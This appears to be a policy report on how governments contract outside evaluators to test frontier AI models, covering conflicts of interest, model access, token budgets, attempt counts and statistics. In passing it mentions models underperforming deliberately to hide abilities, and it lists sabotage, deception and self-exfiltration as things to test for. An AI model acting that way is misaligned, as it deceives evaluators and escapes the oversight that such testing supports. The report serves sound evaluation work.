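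The workshop covered evaluators hired by developers, and the office explicitly said it did not cover the experts whom the Commission may appoint to evaluate a model on its behalf. The EU AI Act already sets criteria for those experts, including independence from AI providers. It is less clear whether contractors under the AI Office's €9 million tender must meet the same criteria. A developer's lawyers would probably raise this question if the Commission used the contractors' results against the developer.

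Evaluators have also written their own standard, AEF-1, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes as requiring them to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Its publisher, the AI Evaluator Forum, has since set minimum conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, cite the forum for the view that evaluators should keep full editorial control and refuse payments that depend on the outcome. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), published by a network of government testing bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, explains how to run automated tests but doesn't cover who is fit to run them.

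American states have gone furthest in writing requirements for evaluators into law. From 2028 Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire independent auditors every year. The auditors must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier AI safety (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), and the law includes detailed rules on screening them for conflicts of interest (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations earn an official designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. These laws don't govern what a national government buys, but a buyer could copy their wording now and later accept California's designation as evidence of competence.

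### What procurement law covers

The UK's Procurement Act 2023 deals mainly with conflicts of interest on the buyer's side. Public bodies must look for conflicts among the ministers, officials and advisers involved in a purchase, and must exclude a supplier if a conflict gives it an unfair advantage that nothing else can remove. The Act helps less when a contractor does business with an AI developer, so the buyer has to deal with that conflict mainly through the contract.

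The European Commission's financial rules go further by letting it reject a bidder whose other interests could harm its performance of the contract. But in 2020 the European Ombudsman concluded that the Commission should have checked more rigorously for such interests when it hired BlackRock, a large investment manager, to study sustainability rules for banks.

American practice recognises three kinds of organisational conflict of interest. A company's other business may impair its objectivity, it may skew the rules by helping to write the specification for work it could then win, or an earlier contract may give it information that rival bidders lack. The last is often the easiest to solve, because the buyer can share the information with all bidders, much as NIST did when it published its answers to bidders' questions.

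### Conflicts between evaluators and developers

An evaluator is most obviously at risk of bias when it also sells services to the company whose model it tests. Kalkar and colleagues compare this conflict of interest to that of the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Under a government contract, the developer doesn't pay for the evaluation directly, but a contractor that hopes for work from the developer still has a reason to be lenient.

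Developers can pay evaluators much more than any government does. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and the consultancy Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also works for governments. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reported that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better.

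The usual remedy for conflicts of interest is to make bidders declare their income from each developer and to bar them from testing a current client's models. Kalkar and colleagues would also ban evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, as American law bans financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients. These rules exclude some of the people who know the models best, and a contractor may charge more to make up for the lost business.

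Separating the contractor's teams is cheaper but less effective. A barrier between two teams can protect confidential information, but it does little for objectivity because the whole company still benefits from keeping the client happy. For this reason, American procurement decisions have long treated such barriers as a weak remedy for bias.

Evaluators also have to keep disclosing their ties to AI developers after the contract begins. The US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, as an outside evaluator (Scale AI, *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI*). In June 2025 Meta, which develops its own models, took a large stake in Scale AI. A declaration signed before then would not have included that stake.

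A contractor can also depend on a developer that pays it nothing. If the contractor mainly tests unreleased models, the developer can hurt it by not inviting it back. In a discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be a pity but would not threaten Redwood's existence. More specialised testers may be less secure. The buyer can reduce this dependence by arranging access in its own name and forbidding side agreements between the contractor and the developer without its consent. But this takes time and staff, and the buyer then has to worry about its own relationship with the developer.

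Shared investors and staff create subtler ties. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many frontier AI experts own shares in frontier AI companies. Kalkar and colleagues support barring people from evaluating a company in which they or their immediate family directly hold shares. Charnock and colleagues discuss rotating evaluators between assessments and imposing cooling-off periods, during which evaluators may not join a company they have assessed or one of its competitors. Cooling-off periods make recruitment harder, and each rotation requires someone new to learn how the developer's systems work.

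None of these rules stops an evaluator from thinking like the developer's staff. The two groups often share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. A second evaluator from another background could notice what the first missed, but the buyer has to pay for both.

### Conflicts built into the work

A contractor that designs the tests and then runs them is partly judging its own work. It may not want to report that a task was broken or that its marking scheme rewarded the wrong answers. It may also have written the tasks to suit its own harness. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) says the boundary between developing and conducting evaluations is sometimes blurred, so complete separation may not be realistic. A task's writers are also often the quickest to see that a bug, rather than the model, caused a failure.

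UK AISI avoids much of this problem when it buys tasks or cyber ranges and runs the tests itself. A buyer that wants one contractor to do everything can pay a second evaluator to repeat a sample of the tests. Repeating a tenth of the tasks will cost more than a tenth of the original testing cost, because the second team has to learn the system first.

Most of the conflicts above encourage a contractor to find too little, but the prospect of further work can encourage it to find too much. If the contractor that runs the quick first tests expects to do the longer follow-up, an alarming result brings it more work. Kalkar and colleagues say that evaluators should not earn more for discovering more failures. The buyer can fix the price of the first stage, decide before testing which results would trigger the next stage, and give that stage to another contractor. Changing contractors could take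 weeks, though, and a government may have only days before a model's release. It could sign up the second contractor in advance, but would probably have to pay it a retainer.

A contractor may have both kinds of incentive, for example, when it wants a developer's goodwill and a larger government contract. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

### Would strict rules leave anyone to hire?

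Many skilled evaluators of frontier AI learned their skills at AI companies. Kalkar and colleagues, who favour strong safeguards, acknowledge that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. Charnock and colleagues conclude that excluding everyone with past connections to a frontier developer would be impractical and undesirable.

Limits on the share of income an evaluator gets from any one client raise a similar difficulty. *Frontier AI Auditing* considers thresholds of 10% and 15% and notes that evaluators may struggle to stay below them because there are so few frontier developers. An evaluator with five clients will get at least 20% of its revenue from the largest.

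The British research contract attracted 18 bids, but this is weak evidence that the shortage is exaggerated, because DSIT didn't publish how many of the bidders were competent or how many had ties to developers. A narrower contract for virology or cyber-attacks would probably attract fewer bids. The size of the wider market is even weaker evidence. DSIT counted more than 524 British companies in AI assurance, but a company that can check a recruitment tool for bias may not know how to test a model's hacking skills.

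Strict conflict-of-interest rules can still leave the buyer with evaluators to choose from. Suppose there are ten qualified evaluators and four developers, and each evaluator works for two of the developers. If the buyer rejects every evaluator that has a developer as a client, none are left. If it only bars evaluators from testing their own clients' models, and the ties are evenly spread, it can choose among five evaluators for each developer. An evaluator might still gain from a bad result for its client's rival, so the buyer should ask about such ties, but it can judge them case by case.

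The rules can also vary with the work. Strict exclusion makes most sense for the people who run the tests and interpret the results, because a past job with the developer matters more when someone is deciding how hard to push its model or what the score means. For task writers, disclosure and outside checking will often be enough. A former employee of the developer can write a chemistry question, for example, with little harm if other experts will check it.

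Governments could also increase the number of evaluators by hiring penetration testers and biologists who have never worked with an AI company, and pairing them with people who know how to elicit a model's abilities. Steady government work would give new evaluators an income that doesn't come from developers. Developing these evaluators could take years, so a buyer with an urgent need may have to accept a contractor with a conflict of interest and pay for a second opinion.

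Even in a small market, the buyer should require evaluators to declare their financial ties, keep staff off evaluations of companies whose shares they own, and accept a fee that doesn't depend on the result. Any bidder can meet these rules at little cost. Under a call-off or ordering agreement, the buyer should ask for a new declaration with every order, because each may involve a different developer.

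## How does the contractor get access to the model?

The government's contract for the evaluation does not bind the developer, which may refuse to let anyone test its model. The contractor can get access if the developer agrees, if the law requires it, or if the government acquired testing rights when it bought the developer's product. If the developer has published the model's weights, the contractor can run its own copy.

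### Voluntary agreements

UK AISI relies on companies to share their models voluntarily. It has no legal power to make them do so, and giving it that power would take legislation (Cavanaugh and Camilleri 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

The weakness of this position became obvious in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models until the US government had tested them, because it wanted to secure American systems first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

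The administration reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the news reports of the request and of the reversal. The institute had missed at least one model by then. UK AISI's first round of automated tests usually takes less than 17 days, so a contractor hired for that round could have lost the whole job. The reversal also left the developers free to decide whether to share their models.

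Nationality can also limit access. Stan mentions that earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A similar order could disrupt an evaluation even at an American contractor if some of its staff are foreign nationals.

The US testing centre, now called CAISI, also relies on agreements with developers. It signed the first ones with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. These agreements allow tests before and after a model's release, including in classified settings. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations and that developers often supplied models with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements let evaluators from other government agencies take part but may not cover private contractors,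 so a buyer should check before signing a contract that depends on this access.

An order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 led to another voluntary scheme, in which developers can give the government and selected partners access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The order rules out compulsory licensing, as 高 (2026) explained in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The scheme covers models with advanced cyber abilities, but the exact threshold is secret. The White House finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A contractor that wasn't among the companies briefed on the framework would struggle to find out whether it could take part.

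### Legal powers in the European Union

Of the three buyers, only the AI Office has a legal power to demand access. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate a model to check whether the developer complies with the Act, if the information the Office has already requested is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, a request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for refusing.

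Article 89 lets the Commission monitor developers, and lets companies that build on a model complain about its developer. Article 93 lets the Commission restrict models and make a developer's promises binding.

The Act says little about the form of access beyond mentioning source code and application programming interfaces (APIs), through which software sends requests to a model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, requires the European Commission's decision to specify the technical means, conditions and time limit for access, and allows it to set a minimum speed and capacity. The Commission can demand access to the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model or everything the developer's own employees can use. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do.

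An evaluator with an AI Office contract gets these rights only if the Commission also appoints it as an independent expert to carry out the evaluation on the Commission's behalf. The regulation allows the Commission to appoint experts after a procurement procedure, so a contractor can be appointed if it meets the Act's criteria. In judging independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership and staff, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer may object to the choice of expert. A contractor that recently worked for a developer might therefore be able to write tests for the AI Office but not run them on that developer's model.

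In April the industry group CCIA Europe called for stronger model security safeguards and proportionate access in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026). The group also wanted the Commission to drop or narrow a power to impose urgent measures before formal proceedings. The final regulation requires access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives and requires the Commission to assess experts' information security before appointing them. But it kept the urgent measures, which can include keeping a model off the market.

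A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that the EU's powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Enforcement begins only in August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

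The office also has limited staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of its evaluation unit just before the powers took effect. The office's first formal requests, on 24 August, asked developers for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It can't evaluate a model for compliance until it has found the developer's information insufficient. A contractor relying on compulsory access may therefore have to wait some time.

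### Is voluntary access enough?

Supporters of voluntary access can point out that CAISI's evaluations have included unreleased models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American institutes several versions of their misuse filters, along with details of how the filters work and where they are known to be weak. A developer that wants to help can explain an odd result or fix a broken connection the same day, whereas one acting under a legal order may do only what the order says and have a lawyer check every reply. A voluntary agreement can also cover a model that the developer has not yet decided to sell.

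The main argument against voluntary access is that the developer decides which model to share, when and for how long. A company has least reason to cooperate when it expects a bad result, which is when the government most needs the evidence. Developers disagree about whether testing should be mandatory. Anthropic supports mandatory testing and independent evaluation, 高 reports, while Google has proposed an independent body to verify voluntary safety audits.

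The American scheme may be less voluntary than it sounds. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that companies can't really refuse once the White House considers a model a national-security risk. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited the launch of another at the government's request. Such pressure can get a contractor access, but it gives the contractor no rights to rely on in a dispute.

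Voluntary access seems good enough for routine tests with cooperative developers, and it has probably been deeper than access under a legal order would have been. But it is a poor basis for an evaluation that could stop a product launch. Britain would gain from having a legal power to require access in reserve, though this would not have fully solved the problem in September, because the developers, which are headquartered in the United States, would have faced a British demand and an American request at the same time.

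### Testing rights in government purchases

A government that buys AI for its own use can write testing rights into the purchase contract. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA) test AI bought for government use. GSA expected CAISI to supply tools and guidance, and planned to produce checklists with NIST for other agencies. The announcement did not mention any new right to test a developer's models.

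Under GSA's new purchasing clause, the government may run automated assessments of a language model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", and may suspend use of the model at any time (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October, although officials could use it earlier. "Safety" and "other factors" might be broad enough to include some capability evaluations.

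But the clause applies only when the government is buying AI, and the right concerns the model it buys. Nothing in Will's account suggests that the seller must provide an unreleased model, remove safeguards or hand over weights. The seller may also be a reseller that can't do any of these things. A right for "the Government" to run tests may not extend to a private evaluator, so the purchase contract should specify whether it does.

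The clause also requires the seller to report some changes within seven days, but only ones that make the model worse, for example by weakening its safeguards or making it less truthful. A capability evaluator also needs to know when the model gets better.

### Models that anyone can download

An evaluator with its own copy of a published model can retrain it, examine its internals and repeat the test a year later on the same version. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the new American scheme for testing before release leaves published models out. A government that wants to test them usually has to start after publication, when anyone can already download them.

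The evaluator still needs somewhere to run the model. The largest ones need many specialised chips, and few small evaluators own enough of them. In February 2026 NIST looked for companies that could do this for CAISI. NIST's *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026), a sources-sought notice, described a service that would:

- host new models within the first few business days after their release
- run them accurately, including their reasoning and use of tools, and have a checklist to confirm this
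- expand quickly when CAISI needed more capacity, without making it reserve everything in advance
- offer many models by default and add others on demand
- keep no data from CAISI's use of the models
- have high uptime, at a price typical for the industry

The host must run the model accurately, because even rare faults can lower its scores. A new model may need particular software settings, and a host may compress the model to save money. If a hosting fault spoiled 1% of the model's tool calls at random, and one bad call ruined an attempt, about 40% of attempts with 50 calls would fail (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Models can often recover from a bad call, so the real loss would probably be smaller, but the evaluator could still mistake it for a lack of ability. To guard against this, the evaluator can first run a few public tests and compare the scores with the developer's.

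Testing a model early can also make the results less accurate, because a host that offers the model on its first day has had little time to find faults. A contract could let testing start early but require the evaluator to repeat a sample of the tests once the host has finished its checks.

The notice was only market research, so it did not need exact figures, but a contract does. "High uptime" could mean 99%, which allows about 100 minutes of downtime a week, or something much stricter. The buyer also needs to state how many requests the host must handle at once and how soon it must add capacity. NIST expected to ask for quotations soon after the notice and award a contract by the end of June 2026.

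### What each level of access lets an evaluator conclude

The kind of access an evaluator has to a model limits what the results can show. The table draws on *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which compares the main kinds of access.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What the results can show |
|---|---|---|
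| Public interface | Use the released product, with its safeguards and usage limits | What an ordinary user can get from it |
| Reduced safeguards | Ask for harmful help with fewer refusals and blocked answers | A better estimate of the underlying ability |
| Visible reasoning | Read the intermediate text that the model writes before it answers | Whether a failure looks like a refusal, poor effort or a real limit |
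| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | A more reliable upper estimate of what it can do |
| Weights or full access to internals | Inspect and change the model's internal workings | The best chance of finding hidden abilities or deliberate underperformance |

Developers usually run separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and they also train the model itself to refuse. "Reduced safeguards" can mean removing either one. If the developer only switches off the filters, the model will still refuse as it was trained to, so the evaluator needs a "helpful-only" version, which has not had that training. If the contract specifies only "safeguards off", the evaluator may receive a model that still refuses many of the tasks. Helpful-only versions also need stricter isolation, since they may do more harm if they reach a real system.

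A low score through the public interface is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A high score is much stronger evidence that the model has the ability, because it did the harmful task with its safeguards on. The evaluator then hardly needs deeper access to prove it.

More access can also save time. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of picking the right answer to a multiple-choice question. In ten attempts, it could easily succeed once or five times. An evaluator who can see the probabilities the model assigns to each answer can read off the 30% directly. This works for short answers but much less well for a break-in that takes hundreds of steps.

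Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access, each combining these kinds of access with information about the model and time to test it. They suggest the lowest for minor updates, the next for large jumps in ability, and the highest when a decision to release the model depends on the result. Even the lowest level includes a helpful-only version, visible reasoning and at least 20 business days of testing. That period comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats it as appropriate for most evaluations. But in 2025, UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators can often find only obvious problems in one to three weeks.

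Developers have reasons to limit access. An evaluator with detailed outputs might work out trade secrets about the model's design, and one that tests several companies' models could unintentionally carry knowledge between them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own computers and giving evaluators temporary, limited accounts. This is plausible for fine-tuning but less certain for full access to a model's internals, which, according to the paper, no outside evaluator had yet tried on a closed model.

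### What the evaluation contract must settle

The buyer should get the developer's consent to the contractor and any subcontractors before testing starts, preferably in writing and with each one named. If the contractor has to get this consent instead, the contract should set a deadline and let the buyer see the terms. Otherwise the contractor might accept confidentiality duties that stop it from giving the buyer its full results. The consent should also cover where the work is done and any nationality rules.

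The contract should identify the exact version of the model, because developers sometimes change the model behind a product's name, and an unreleased model may change several times in a month. It should also give the version number, the settings, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the safeguards that are switched on. The buyer should ask the developer to keep that version available until the buyer has accepted the report, so that the contractor can repeat any doubtful tests. The contract should provide for a short retest if the developer releases a different version from the one tested.

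The contract should set the access period and the usage limit together, because the limit determines how quickly the tests can run. Suppose an evaluation has 100 tasks, the model attempts each one ten times, and each attempt uses 2 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), for a total of 2 billion. At a limit of 1 million tokens a minute, the tests take at least 33 hours. At 100,000 a minute, they take about two weeks, so a contractor with one week of access would have to drop half the attempts. The buyer therefore needs to secure a high enough limit from the developer, and should start the access period only when the connection works at that speed.

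Someone also has to pay for the computing. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the same tests would cost $20,000, and repeating them with better prompts could cost several times as much. If the contractor pays out of a fixed fee, it saves money by making fewer attempts, which tends to lower the model's measured ability. The buyer should pay the actual cost up to a ceiling, or ask the developer to provide the computing free. A developer that provides the computing can limit the testing by limiting the supply, but this is a smaller problem than the one a fixed fee creates.

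The contract must also say what happens if the contractor has access problems it didn't cause. These terms would be a reasonable starting point.

| Problem | Dates | Fee | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access is late | Deadlines move by the length of the delay | The buyer pays a daily rate for reserved staff, up to a cap | The contractor finishes preparing and tests its software on another model |
| Access is narrower than planned | The parties agree new dates within a few days | The buyer pays for the reduced work and any redesign | The report states which conclusions the tests can no longer support |
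| The developer withdraws access | Testing stops, and the buyer decides by a fixed date whether to wait | The buyer pays for finished work and costs that the contractor can't avoid | The contractor delivers its tasks, software and partial results, or tests a different model |

A buyer may prefer to pay only if the tests go ahead, but the contractor will then charge for the risk. If it has to reserve staff for a £200,000 job and sees a one-in-five chance of losing the whole fee, it needs to charge £250,000 to break even on average. A small organisation might not bid at all, because one cancelled job could leave it unable to pay its staff. Paying this way would also make the contractor more dependent on the developer's goodwill, since the developer could cost it the fee by withdrawing access.

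The government can reduce the risk from a developer refusing access by buying the work in two parts. It can pay for the tasks and software when they pass their own checks, and order the test run once the developer has confirmed access. If the developer refuses, the government still has a test it can run on the next model.

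## What must the contract say about the measurement?

In March 2025 the US AI Safety Institute was looking for suppliers who could test how well models write software and do AI research. NIST (2025), its parent agency, published a sources-sought notice that covers the subject of the tests in detail but hardly mentions how to measure anything. A supplier would do one or more of these jobs:

- develop benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, and ways of scoring them
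- write tasks for automated tests, with data on how people perform, such as how long experts take
- design evaluation methods and carry them out
- build software that generates tasks, environments and scores

The notice also lists the abilities to test, including building and repairing software, forming and testing ideas about how to design AI models, and managing large training runs. Another group covers sabotage, deception and a model's ability to copy itself out of the developer's control. Suppliers needed to have assessed frontier models before and to have technical staff with three to five years in AI. Experience of assessing AI products for purchase did not count.

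NIST left open how many times a model should attempt each task, how hard the contractor should work on elicitation, how precise the results should be and how NIST would pay. If the final contract also left these matters open, the contractor would decide them, and the cheapest choices usually make a model look weaker than it is.

A buyer can borrow some wording from official guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 that covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests and reporting the results. NIST wrote the draft mainly for evaluators' technical staff but also asked procurement specialists to comment. The guidance is voluntary, so it binds a contractor only if the contract requires it.

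### The decision and the claim

The statement of work should begin with the decision the result will inform. For example, a government may have to decide whether to send small firms an urgent warning about petty criminals using a model to steal customer records. It might set the threshold for a warning at a 5% success rate, because a criminal who attacks 20 firms with a 5% chance each time has a 64% chance of getting into at least one.

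The contractor then tests the claim that, with up to 10 million tokens per attempt, the model captures the flag on small-firm networks less than 5% of the time. The contract has to define each part of that claim. Almost any report would satisfy a vaguer instruction, such as "assess the model's cyber capabilities."

The claim has to mention effort because a model's score can depend heavily on it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, report that GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one kind of software flaw in an early test, but 71% at the first attempt with better supporting software. They conclude that evaluations can show a model has an ability but can't establish an upper limit on its abilities.

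Barnett and Thiergart are right about absolute limits, but a government often needs to know something narrower, such as what a criminal with a given amount of skill and money could do. They accept that evaluations could answer this in principle, provided the evaluators are better than the attackers at getting results from the model. Evaluators can plausibly meet that condition when the attacker is a petty criminal, but it is much harder when the attacker is a hostile state.

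### Choosing tasks and proving that they work

Small firms' networks vary widely. Before the contractor builds any test networks, it and the buyer should agree on which differences matter (such as the software, the type of weakness and the number of steps to the database) and how many tasks will cover each. Otherwise the contractor will probably build the kinds it finds easiest.

Each task also needs proof that it can be solved. DSIT's orders for cyber ranges required a solver, such as a script that carries out the intended solution, for every task. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows why a solver is needed. It describes tests that public bodies from eight countries and the European Commission ran together to improve their methods. In the cyber part, two openly released models made ten attempts at each task in two public benchmarks, Intercode (79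 tasks) and Cybench (40 tasks).

The instructions for one Intercode task named a file encrypt.txt, but it was actually called encrypt.py. This mistake alone caused four out of ten attempts to fail. In another task, both models failed every time. At least one of them couldn't fetch a file from the internet, although the file opened normally in a web browser.

A solver could have completed that second task on its author's own computer. The contract should therefore require the solver to run in the final environment, with the same tools, user account and network restrictions as the model. This matters most when the range is cut off from the internet, because older public tasks often need a connection.

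A solver proves that the intended route works, but there may be other routes. Someone should read the records of successful attempts to see how the model succeeded, and the contract should state which unplanned routes count. If the model guesses a weak password that the author set by accident, that should probably count, because a criminal could do the same at a real firm. If it finds the flag in a file left behind by the grading software, the result is not evidence that it can break into a system.

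### Elicitation effort and the token budget

The contract can set a minimum number of staff days for elicitation, and require practice tasks that don't appear in the final test and a record of each change and its effect. A promise to make "reasonable efforts" would be hard to enforce. The contract also needs a rule for when to stop. For example, the contractor could stop when two consecutive rounds of changes each raise the practice score by less than two percentage points.

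The contract should not prescribe a particular prompt. In the joint exercise, telling the models to reason in more detail did not help, and one model's average success on Intercode fell from 67.5% to 62%. The models also reacted differently to the setting that controls how random their answers are. Seah and colleagues recommend trying different settings on a few typical tasks before testing each model in full.

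The most expensive choice is usually the token budget, which limits how much text a model can process during an attempt. The joint exercise found almost no benefit from budgets above 1 million tokens. But UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the institute's narrow cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million, and some took 50 million. Much of the difference is probably due to the models, because UK AISI also found that newer models make better use of a large budget. If a contract copied the limit from the joint exercise, the evaluation could miss much of what a new model can do.

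The token budget can greatly affect the result. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% chance of completing cyber tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million, they had the same chance of completing tasks that take about 14 hours.

Larger token budgets soon become expensive, though. UK AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of that size costs twice as much as the one before. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, an attempt costs $25 with 2.5 million tokens and $500 with 50 million.

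The contract can require the contractor to test a sample of tasks at increasing budgets, instead of a single one, until the success rate stops rising or spending reaches a ceiling. The report should give the score at each budget and, if the score is still rising at the ceiling, describe the final score as a minimum. The buyer may also want a low fixed budget to compare models over time. UK AISI kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens for this purpose, because without one the latest models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate how long a task they could manage.

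### How many attempts are enough?

If the model's true success rate were 5%, the probability that 59 independent attempts would all fail is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.049. So if the model fails to capture the flag in all 59 attempts, the evaluator can exclude a success rate of 5% or more at 95% confidence. Fifty-eight failures would not be enough, because the probability would be slightly above 0.05. The table gives the number of attempts needed to exclude other rates, and the computing cost if each attempt uses 10 million tokens at $10 per million.

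| Success rate to exclude | Attempts needed, all failures | Computing cost for one task |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | $2,900 |
| 5% or more | 59 | $5,900 |
| 3% or more | 99 | $9,900 |
| 1% or more | 299 | $29,900 |

Lowering the threshold from 5% to 3% therefore raises the price of this part of the work by 68%. With 50 million tokens per attempt, every price in the table would be five times as high. A buyer with a fixed budget has to choose between more attempts and longer ones.

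Ten attempts, the number in the joint exercise, would exclude only success rates of about 26% or more. Seah and colleagues found that going from five attempts to ten did little to reduce the uncertainty in their average scores. That finding is useful for comparing averages across many tasks, but it doesn't help a buyer worried about rare successes.

If the model succeeds once, excluding a 5% success rate takes 93 attempts instead of 59, and the contractor has to choose that number in advance. If it runs 59 attempts and continues to 93 only after seeing one success, it has two chances to exclude the 5% rate, and the probability of doing so wrongly when the true rate is 5% rises to about 7.5%.

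Evaluators can still save money by stopping early. UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that runs more attempts where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. The contract only has to require the contractor to set its stopping rule before testing and account for that rule when calculating confidence.

### Why one task says little about the others

The 59 attempts rule out a 5% success rate only on the task that the model attempted. Suppose the model can always break into one small-firm network in ten and never into the rest. Its average success rate is 10%, twice the government's threshold. If the contractor picks one network at random and runs all 59 attempts on it, the contractor has a 90% chance of seeing no successes.

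The contractor could instead make one attempt on each of 59 networks, drawn at random from the agreed range. If every attempt failed, the buyer could rule out an average success rate of 5% or more across that range. The attempts would cost $5,900, but building the networks would cost $295,000, assuming $5,000 each. Building 20 networks and making several attempts on each would reduce the building cost to $100,000. If every attempt failed, the buyer could then rule out that the model reliably breaks into 14% or more of such networks.

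These figures apply only if the networks differ in design. If 59 networks differ only in the names of their computers, they provide little more evidence than one. Attempts can also share a fault. In the joint exercise, running the task with the unreachable file 59 times would have produced 59 failures, and the buyer would have learned nothing about the model.

### Reporting uncertainty

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published as AI 800-3, deals with the same problem for benchmarks. It defines benchmark accuracy as how well a model does on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy as how well it would do on the wider set of similar questions. The government's claim about small-firm networks concerns generalized accuracy, so the contract should require that measure.

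The choice between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can change the conclusion. The confidence interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it allows for the chance that another set of questions would have been harder or easier. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the paper, one model may be significantly better than another on the benchmark without being significantly better in general.

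The paper mainly proposes using generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. CAISI and NIST tried this on results from 22 language models and three public benchmarks. The method often gave narrower confidence intervals than simple averages, but it relies on more assumptions, which evaluators can only partly check.

Repeated runs can also show where the uncertainty comes from. The models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, one about simple tables and one about logic. They tended to get the same table questions right or wrong each time, but their answers to the logic questions varied more between runs. In a break-in test, the first pattern would mean that some firms are in serious danger and others are fairly safe, while the second would mean that a persistent attacker has some chance against almost any firm.

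A buyer doesn't need to require this method, which may not work well with only 20 tasks, but should require the result of every attempt so that another statistician can repeat the analysis. Each score in the report should also come with a confidence interval and the number of tasks and attempts.

### Human baselines and uplift studies

The terms for a human baseline should cover who the experts are, how many attempt each task, and how to count those who don't finish. If the contractor averages only the times of those who finish, a task that most of the experts didn't finish may look quick.

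Baseline times also help the buyer estimate the cost of testing. UK AISI found, using its own cyber tasks and a set of software tasks, that an AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. The pattern is rough and may not hold in other fields.

An uplift study needs more detailed terms, including the number of participants, which matters as much as the number of attempts in an automated test. Suppose 10% of novices can complete a task unaided and the buyer would be worried if the model raised that to 20%. The study would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance level. With 30 in each, it would probably miss a real increase of that size.

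The contract should fix the number of participants and the main outcome before recruitment begins. It should also state how to count people who drop out, and whether the unaided group may use the internet or other AI models. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 practitioners about the difficulties of these studies. The solutions they describe include standard task libraries and "versioned" infrastructure, which lets researchers identify which setup produced a result. Versioning would be particularly useful in a study that lasts for months, since the software or the model could change partway through.

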